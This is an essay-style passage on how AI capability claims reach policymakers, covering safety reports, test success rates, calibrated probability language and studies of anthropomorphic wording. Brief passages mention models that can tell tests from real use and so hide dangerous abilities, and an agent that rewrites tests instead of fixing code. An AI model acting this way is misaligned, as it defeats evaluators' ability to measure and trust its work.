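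A crash rate leaves out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident doesn't count towards its injury-crash rate. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

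The average may also hide differences between kinds of road. A car could have an excellent record over millions of miles of city streets and still handle freeway construction zones badly, especially if it rarely encounters them. To make a decision about freeways, regulators would need to know how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many construction zones they passed through safely. Several failures in 100 construction zones would be much more alarming than several in 100,000.

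Even 270 million miles is too few to show how much Waymo's cars reduce deaths, though the evidence that they are involved in fewer injury crashes is strong. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over that distance. If a company's cars had caused none, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, hardly better than the human average.

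A transport minister could describe Waymo's safety record this way: "By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers up to June 2026. In November, California took them off freeways after several drove into a construction closure." The second sentence alone would suggest that the cars are more dangerous than people, and someone who heard only the first would not understand why California paused their freeway driving.

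## Expert panels and government reports

Few officials have time to compare METR's tests with Epoch's index and OpenAI's records, so governments ask panels of experts to read the evidence and agree on what it supports. A statement that people with different views agree on carries more weight than a company's announcement. But the statement has usually been summarized several times before a minister reads it, and each summary can leave out a condition the experts included.

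### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. According to its abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The United States is not on the list of nations, although Bengio and colleagues note that most leading models come from there.

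A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a full draft. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report describes. The writers decide which comments to act on.

Governments can comment through their nominees but cannot block a sentence. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair settles the wording if the panel can't agree, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these rules for the first edition, but its web page on the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, still included them while the second edition was being prepared.

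The UK government said it had drawn on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN. The IPCC gives governments much more power, because their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This takes days of negotiation and can make the wording cautious, but a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. Bengio's procedure is quicker and protects the writers, but it doesn't commit any government to the findings.

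Most disagreement appears in the text itself, and some of it is easy to use. For example, a pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Bengio and colleagues report median answers of 20% from specialists in AI forecasting and 8% from skilled general forecasters, so readers can see how far apart the groups were and that neither thought such progress probable.

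Other passages are less informative. A table of what AI can and cannot do is headed "Most experts agree", which could mean 55% of experts or 95%. The report presents four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, ranging from a halt in progress to AI that matches people at all mental work. It calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities, so a finance minister can't tell which to budget for.

### Half an hour or several hours?

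The full report opens with a page of key developments and a three-page executive summary, and each section starts with a box of key information. The team also published an extended summary for policymakers and a press release. Two of these shorter versions describe the same ability very differently.

The page of key developments says that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says that in 2025 leading systems became able to complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". A journalist who read both could reasonably conclude that one was wrong.

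The first claim comes from the chapter on capabilities, where Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems succeed at 50% of software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. "Reliably" therefore means four times out of five. The chapter cites METR's first time-horizon paper, from March 2025, and a METR post from that July. The figures match METR's result for GPT-5, which came out in August, so they must come from a later update.

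The press release gives neither a success rate nor a source for its figure. The only present-day figures of that size in the report are for 50% success, so the release probably relies on them. METR had also estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, also at 50% success. The required success rate therefore explains the difference. For GPT-5, lowering it from 80% to 50% makes the tasks the model can complete more than five times as long.

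The report projects that AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027, again at 80% success. Because of the omission, someone who read only the press release would think they already can.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had published a third figure two months earlier in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Document | Length of task for a person | Success rate |
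|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, key developments | about half an hour | 80% |
| Safety Report, press release | "multiple hours" | not stated, probably 50% |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report*, summary | over an hour | just over 40% |

The institute used its own tasks, so its figure would differ from METR's even at the same success rate. But its list of milestones gives the task length and the success rate in one sentence, which neither of the other two summaries does.

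"Reliably" also overstates an 80% success rate. In the chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues say that this rate is probably too low for AI to work alone in many professional settings. A technical supplement adds that success falls below 25% on four-hour tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a curve of METR's type that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at two and a half hours is still at about 41% at four hours. Actual results can depart from a fitted curve, but readers of the supplement will imagine a much sharper limit than METR's method implies.

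The report and the press release could both have used this sentence, which is barely longer than either original: "In tests in 2025, the best AI agents completed about four in five software tasks that take a person 25 minutes, and half of those that take two hours."

### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into improving its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, a model's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how well people performed with its help.

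They write that tests often overstate a system's practical value. Tests can also understate what a system can do. A dangerous ability may not show up in testing because some models can tell a test from real use, or because the testers did too little to draw it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do at their best, because its testers don't always give them as much computing time or as good tools as possible. Officials should therefore ask which parts of the real job a test of a useful capability left out, and how hard testers tried to bring out a dangerous one.

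### Apprentices, experts and percentages

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's own tests of more than 30 leading models over two years, instead of reviewing published research. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a summary meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". The report doesn't name the models, because its purpose is to show trends, so a public office can't use it to choose a product.

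For cybersecurity, the institute sorts tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Most people can understand these labels more easily than a score on a hacking benchmark. But the labels describe only the tasks. A model that completes half the apprentice-level tasks isn't "as good as an apprentice" unless apprentices also complete about half, and it doesn't have the other skills an employer expects from an apprentice.

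The definitions also shift between versions. An apprentice has less than one year of experience in the list of milestones, but one to three years in the glossary. An expert has at least ten years in the report, while the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the expert-level task requires "up to 10 years". The glossary classes a person with three to ten years of experience as a practitioner, one level below an expert. Familiar labels need fixed definitions as much as technical terms do, because readers won't think to look them up.

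Comparisons with scientists are also clearer when they give both scores instead of the percentage difference between them. The institute reports that today's models are up to 90% better than human experts at advising on problems in laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%, so a score almost 90% higher is about 83%. Writing "Models scored about 83% and experts 44%" also shows that the experts got fewer than half the marks. Similarly, the best models scored 60% higher than the experts on biology questions, or about 61% against 38%.

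The institute also found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded, as many readers will assume. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, so 54 in 100 would succeed with AI. That is a large effect, but it is 2.7 times as many people. A security minister would have learned more from the two success rates than from the ratio.

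### The UN panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a broader subject than Bengio's group of writers. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Minkara writes on a UN information page that its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations and will serve until February 2029. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

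The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that people from all five of the UN's regional groups wrote the report. The UN report covers economics, human rights, culture, child safety and security, whereas Bengio and colleagues limited their second edition to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The UN report will therefore interest an education minister more, while Bengio and colleagues' report is better suited to a security agency.

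Before the panel existed, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from an Oxford research group, proposed giving governments a say by letting an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. The group argued that this would encourage political support. It would also have let governments outvote scientists on questions of fact, a serious drawback when several of those governments own or subsidise AI companies.

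The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", but at the launch Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait," according to UN News (2026). A politician can reasonably say this, but readers who first hear of the findings in such a speech could easily think the scientists had recommended it.

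### How quickly the reports went out of date

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models released up to that October. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting a doubling every few months, with recent models above its earlier trends. Two models had also completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, a kind of task that the December report had said models still struggled with.

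The Safety Report became outdated just as quickly. It listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do, but Cotra's examples called that into question a month later. It also listed mathematics that needs "novel insight", but in May OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The report also cites experts who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

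The UN report came out about ten weeks before Astra. The United Nations (2026) has promised the panel's first full report for 2027, so for months governments will cite a document older than the models they use.

These delays are hard to avoid, because a hundred reviewers need time to read. Bengio and colleagues accept evidence published before December 2025 and describe reviews such as theirs as "static snapshots". But they give that date in the introduction, not in the table that people quote. A panel could put the date in the table's heading ("What AI could not do in November 2025") and say which entries it expects to change first. The finding that tests don't fully predict performance in real use has lasted much better than the list of weaknesses.

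### Words with fixed meanings

The Safety Report uses "likely", "plausible" and "reliably" in their everyday senses. The IPCC instead uses calibrated language, which means fixed words for likelihood or confidence, each tied to a defined range or grade of evidence. The main terms on its likelihood scale are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
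| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a "very likely" event is also "likely". A second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, grades how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. Authors can use it to distinguish a coin toss, where the odds are well known, from a question that nobody has studied, although both might get a probability of 50%.

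The fixed meanings help the authors agree with one another, but readers may not interpret the terms as intended. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. For "very likely", which means at least 90%, the average estimate was closer to two thirds. Readers also took "very unlikely" to mean a much higher probability than the IPCC intended. Giving people the table of definitions did not solve the problem.

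Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. Nearly everywhere, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. When the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' estimates were closer to the intended meaning and they distinguished better between the terms. Many estimates still fell outside the intended range.

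For AI, this pull towards the middle would lead readers to underestimate some capabilities and overestimate others. They would be less sure than the panel intended if it called it "very likely" that a model can find security flaws, and more alarmed than it intended if it called it "very unlikely" that a model can help a novice build a weapon. The obvious remedy is to put the numerical probability in the sentence, which adds three or four words.

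Capability claims also need both a success rate for the system and a likelihood showing how sure the panel is, while a climate forecast often needs only one number. If a system completes 45 of 50 tasks, its measured success rate is 90%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. "The system is 90% likely to do these tasks" confuses the success rate with the panel's certainty. A panel could write instead that the system completed 45 of 50 tasks and very likely (more than 90% probability) succeeds on at least three quarters of similar ones. If it also uses "reliably", it should define the word as a specific success rate and use it consistently.

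### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Press officers often cut numerical ranges because they fear that doubt will make the public trust a finding less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at Cambridge and elsewhere published five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others with a vague warning that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website.

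People who saw a range or a warning noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty, whereas they have to guess the amount when told only that "there is some uncertainty."

These results support giving ranges for AI estimates, although the experiments mostly used official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Readers may question whether such an imprecise estimate is useful, but the evidence justifies that doubt, so it is not a reason to print "12 hours" alone.

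### Can a panel leave values out?

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the 2024 rules require their report to be neutral on policy. Readers still tend to draw policy conclusions from it. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a short page summarizing the report, repeats that the report makes no recommendations, but then says that the uncertainty about AI's future "highlights a further need" for developers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone, because a government also has to decide how much cost and delay it will accept to reduce a risk.

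Some philosophers argue that the scientists cannot stay neutral even if they leave all advice to others. In 1953, Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of a deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

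Let p be the probability that an AI system can do a task, A the harm from saying it "can" if it can't, and B the harm from saying nothing if it can. Saying "can" has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)A is less than pB, or equivalently when p is greater than A/(A + B).

Suppose a panel considers whether a model can help novices make a biological weapon, and judges that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should issue the warning if the probability is above 10%. For the claim that a model can read chest scans without a doctor, a false claim might be nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, so the panel should make the claim only if the probability is above 90%. If both claims are 50% likely given the evidence, the panel will write that a model "can" help novices make the weapon, but it won't write that a model "can" read the scans without a doctor.

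Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let each user weigh the consequences of being wrong. A batch of vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the laboratory can't know every use people will make of its result. In the AI example, the panel would write "50%" in both cases and let the ministries concerned choose the threshold.

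Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 50% has accepted the claim that the probability is 50%. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by showing that such judgements begin long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist has reason to read a borderline slide differently depending on whether they are more afraid of missing a poison or of prompting needless regulation.

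AI testing also relies on people's judgement in borderline cases. The AI Security Institute scores laboratory procedures from 1 to 10 and treats anything below 5 as unworkable. METR's staff decide whether an agent solved a task or exploited a loophole. If these judgements are biased in one direction, the probability that the panel gives the minister will be too, and the minister won't be able to see why.

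Isaac Levi gave a different reply in 1960, arguing that scientists can follow their profession's standards of evidence instead of weighing the consequences in each case. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that they can also hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, and gave the IPCC's language as an example. "Between 30% and 70%" is much safer to assert than "50%". Katie Steele had objected in 2012 that a fixed vocabulary forces scientists to weigh consequences again. A scientist who puts a probability at 88% must choose between "likely", which understates it, and "very likely", which overstates it, and the choice depends on which error seems worse.

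Rudner and Douglas are right that no panel can remove values from every step. Somebody has to choose what to test, and Bengio and colleagues chose emerging risks over benefits. But this is less of a problem for a plain description than for a verdict. "The agent completed 45 of 50 tasks" involves fewer debatable judgements than "the agent is reliable", and a reader with different priorities can still use it. Professional standards also help, since a single report for 30 governments can't use a different threshold for each.

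Neutrality in the working sense is therefore achievable, but writers must both avoid loaded words and require the same evidence for saying a model "can" do something, whether the capability is welcome or alarming. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not quite apply the same standard throughout. It gives success rates for its software milestones, but for cybersecurity it reports that models "started completing expert-level tasks", based on the first model to complete any. A security agency has good reason to report a first success early, but it should then say how many expert-level tasks the model attempted and how many it completed, so that readers can decide how worried to be.

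## How readers respond to wording and numbers

An accurate sentence about AI can still leave readers with a false belief, because they interpret it based on what they already think AI is. Surveys give some evidence of what people think about AI, and a few experiments have tested whether wording changes their views.

### What people believe AI can do

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults, of whom 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. But the 51% who did not use chatbots probably depend mainly on other people's descriptions of what AI can do. When thinking of AI, 29% of respondents thought first of chatbots and 8% of robots or science fiction. These two groups will understand a claim such as "AI can now do a week's work" very differently.

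These questions did not cover what AI can do. A YouGov (2026) poll came closer, asking 1,099 American adults at the start of April how much they trusted AI to do four things. Some respondents were not sure.

| Trust AI to... | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
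| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

The answers about original ideas suggest that many people underestimate AI. GPT-5.2 Pro had proved a version of an open Erdős problem three months before the poll, and OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture seven weeks after the poll. But someone may believe that AI can have an original idea without trusting it to have one when they need it. In early 2026, AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The question about accurate information has no right answer because it doesn't specify the system or the kind of information.

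In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults factual questions about how chatbots work. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed the responses. Forty-five percent of respondents said a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a prewritten script. Only 28% chose the answer the post counts as correct, that the chatbot is "guessing what words should come next". Regular users did no better, at 27%.

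People who think a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database may trust it too much, because such a database would not invent a court case. They may also dismiss a real discovery as a search result, because a database could not prove a theorem that nobody had proved before. The "correct" answer is also incomplete, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

In several experiments, people have overestimated how accurate or helpful AI is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's explanation of its answer and judged how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those models are now old, but *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also found that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks. Participants misjudged their own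 use of AI as well. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's help on much harder work. They thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

There is less evidence about officials. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27% said AI had informed their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, but this figure does not measure whether they know AI's limits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. The surveys covered AI's future impact and regulation, and both predate most of the systems now in use.

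A parliament's research service could fill this gap cheaply by asking members to guess what share of the Remote Labor Index's 240 freelance projects the best AI agent completed to a professional standard. It could then compare their guesses with the actual figure, 41%.

### McDermott's complaint

Researchers have argued about human-like words for AI for at least 50 years. In 1976 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. He called names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proof, and may mislead himself and others. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

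The same check works on benchmarks. A reader can imagine that a "legal reasoning" test is called "test 34" and see whether its questions still seem to require reasoning.

### Words with two meanings

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) extend McDermott's complaint from programmers to the whole industry. They argue that words such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "agent" have a narrow technical meaning for specialists and a much richer one for everybody else. A company benefits when the public hears the richer meaning, and can say it meant the narrow one if somebody objects. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". In their view, a speaker can do this without intending to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding was foreseeable.

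A well-known paper by Jason Wei and colleagues describes chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but far more people read a paper's title than its caveats, and this title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of literal replacements to help researchers talk to journalists and policymakers. Three of them appear below, shortened where necessary, each with a plainer alternative.

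| Term | Literal replacement | Plainer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "Multi-step pattern completion over learned representations" | The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. |
| Hallucination | "Output divergence from training distribution" | The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist. |
| Agent | "Model wrapped in a control loop" that has memory, tools and a policy for selecting tasks | A program that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser |

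Few legislators would understand the replacements in the middle column, and the one for "hallucination" also seems to be wrong. An invented citation usually looks like a real one, which makes it a likely output for a model trained on real citations. LaCroix and colleagues themselves describe a fictitious citation as "a statistically-likely sequence given its training distribution". Their entry for "superintelligence", "Speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", is a judgement about the technology rather than a literal description.

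The Searchlight survey suggests that about half the public doesn't know what "hallucination" means in AI, so public documents should use a different word. In the survey, 51% of people knew the meaning, but 21% thought it means that "the AI creates images in its mind" and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed the system. *How do people think AI works?* concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. The survey doesn't show this, because someone can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the technical term.

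LaCroix and colleagues accept that some metaphors are useful. Researchers borrowed "reward" and "learning" from psychology to build reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists later used the resulting algorithms to explain how dopamine neurons work. LaCroix and colleagues think such words did less harm when only specialists read them. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether the words mislead today's readers.

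### The case for human-like words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reason for describing machines in human terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses its parts and the laws of physics, the design stance uses its purpose, and the intentional stance uses the beliefs and goals one would expect it to have. It is practically impossible to predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its chips, but someone who assumes that it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat to its queen will often predict the move correctly, whether or not the computer has any inner life.

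Saying that an AI agent is "trying" to do something can help people supervise it. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a program until it passes a set of automated tests. A manager who thinks "the agent is trying to pass the tests" will expect that it might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. A description of the agent's calculations, however accurate, would not lead anyone to check for this. The shorthand misleads when people infer too much from it. For example, they may expect an agent to keep its goal from one day to the next, as a person usually would, when it may keep no trace of the goal after the task ends.

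Literal descriptions can also make an AI system sound less capable than it is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) criticises slogans such as "just autocomplete" as well as talk of "protominds". The autocomplete slogan is partly true, because developers first train language models to predict the next token in a text, but it doesn't describe how good the output is. To make the product that people use, developers train the model further and give it tools, stored information and a way to act on the results of its own outputs. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, even though each step still consists of predicting tokens.

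Lin finds the same confusion in publishers' rules for authors. In April 2026, the policies of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science described generative AI as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This description specifies no system, task or date, so no test could refute it. Lin recommends asking which creative or critical tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them.

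### One sentence, three versions

Both approaches can be tried on GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem No. 1, a conjecture from 1931.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Human-like | "GPT-6 Astra reasoned its way to a disproof of a conjecture from 1931." |
| Literal | "GPT-6 Astra performed multi-step pattern completion, and its output was a disproof of a conjecture from 1931." |
| Task-based | "In two of four attempts, GPT-6 Astra produced a disproof of a conjecture from 1931, and a computer checked every step." |

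The human-like version is short and conveys that Astra did something difficult. But Astra failed in half its attempts at this conjecture and never settled most of the others it tried. A reader who takes "reasoned" in its everyday sense may wrongly expect Astra to find the disproof again whenever someone asks, and to do well on similar problems.

The literal description, "multi-step pattern completion," gives no better idea of what Astra can do, because it would apply equally well to a failed proof or a shopping list. It could also wrongly suggest that Astra merely rearranged existing solutions, when the problem had been open for more than 90 years.

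The task-based version leaves out how Astra found the disproof, which most decisions don't depend on. It lets readers judge the achievement without settling whether a machine can reason. Unlike the other two versions, it also gives a success rate. The missing figures matter more than the word "reasoned", which would do little harm in a text that also gave the rate.

### Changing only the words

Much of the dispute assumes that human-like wording changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with Americans who had no background in computer science. They recruited them between January and May 2026 through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and kept 815 of 900 responses after a reading comprehension test.

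Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems such as those of Netflix and Amazon. The researchers prepared two versions of each set of excerpts, with the same content but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to test whether a single reading session could change anyone's views.

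Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Their answers produced 13 measures, one of which combined six of the others.

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are three times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely should then be 75% sure that the wording has no effect.

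| Human-like against neutral wording | Favoured no effect | Inconclusive | Favoured an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies together | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weakly) |
| Recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |

By contrast, the articles about catastrophic risks clearly changed some views. Readers rated AI's impact on society less positively (Bayes factor 147,324) and were less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). A Bayes factor of 37 means that someone who started at even odds should be about 97% sure of the change. The evidence for these two changes is much stronger than the evidence that wording has no effect, most of which Hou and colleagues describe as moderate. For the same articles, the results favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers, or in their overall view of whether AI will replace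 human work.

Hou and colleagues report that Inie and colleagues (2024) and Dorsch and Deroy (2025) also found, in two earlier experiments, that human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products. The effect may still depend on the product and the words.

Prolific participants are not typical of the American public, and each person in the study took part in only one session. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over years of news stories, or matter because so many people read those stories.

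None of the questions asked what current systems can do, which further limits what the results show about capability claims. The closest ones asked whether AI would equal or surpass human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. In the language-model groups, only the question about teachers showed any evidence of an effect. One weak result among 13 could easily be due to chance, but it concerns the kind of belief that a capability claim is most likely to change.

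The neutral packets may also have kept some human comparisons. The comprehension test for the language-model packets included "an in-depth reasoning process" and "PhD students" among its answer choices. If both groups read that a model performs like a doctoral student, a few neutral verbs elsewhere probably made little difference.

One of the editing rules can change the meaning of a capability claim. To make the AI sound less human, the researchers sometimes described it as a tool, changing "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". This is reasonable for a recommendation system, because a company decides what the system is for. But applying the rule to the Erdős problem would give "Researchers used GPT-6 Astra to disprove a conjecture", which suggests that the researchers did much of the mathematics. How much people helped is part of the claim, so a writer should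 state it directly.

### Changing the message

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find that presentation matters, but the study changed much more than the verbs. 470 Americans watched either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long. Following Dennett's three stances, the videos presented language models as machines that work in a certain way, as tools for certain tasks, or as possible companions with intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

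People who watched the companion video gave higher average ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for physical capacities, such as feeling tired, hardly differed. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. The result held up in a second study of 604 people in August 2025, nine months after the first.

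The companion group believed more in the models' minds than the tool group did, but rated its trust in their outputs lower, at 4.31 compared with 4.77. Calling AI "a useful tool" in a briefing may therefore encourage people to rely on it, even if the phrase sounds modest.

The second study also tested reliance directly. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They agreed with Theta on about 75% of the questions, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall. But the video did matter when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% of its consistent answers but only 57% of its inconsistent ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. Explaining how the technology works may make people more alert to signs of error, but it didn't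 help them notice errors in answers that sounded consistent.

The two teams' results are compatible because the teams tested different things. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the content the same, whereas Chen and colleagues changed what the video said about AI. Viewers seem to have partly believed the video that presented language models as companions. Chen and colleagues also measured beliefs about mental capacities, which are closely related to that video's message, while Hou and colleagues measured views on topics such as jobs and safety testing, which are less directly related to verb choice. Both teams measured only immediate effects, and neither asked people to estimate how often an AI system succeeds at a task.

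Together, the experiments suggest that an editor with limited time should check a text's claims before its verbs. Changing "thinks" to "processes" in a press release will probably help readers less than removing an unsupported comparison with doctoral students.

### Changing the examples and figures

People also draw conclusions from examples of what an AI system gets right and wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 cases, across 79 tasks, in which people saw how a model did on one question and judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but the models' strengths did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

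A newer AI model can be more accurate overall even though its users see more mistakes. Suppose there are 100 questions, and people trust AI with only the 50 that look easy to them. An older model gets 45 of those right and 15 of the other 50, for a total of 60. A newer model gets 40 of the easy-looking questions right and all 50 of the others, for a total of 90. Its users see 10 mistakes, compared with 5 for the older model's users.

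Writers have reason to choose examples that correct readers' expectations. A description of the newer model should include a mistake on an easy-looking question as well as a success on a hard one. Most research on vividness has compared stories with statistics, and offers less guidance on which examples to choose. The 2024 models are long out of date, but people may well still generalise in the same way.

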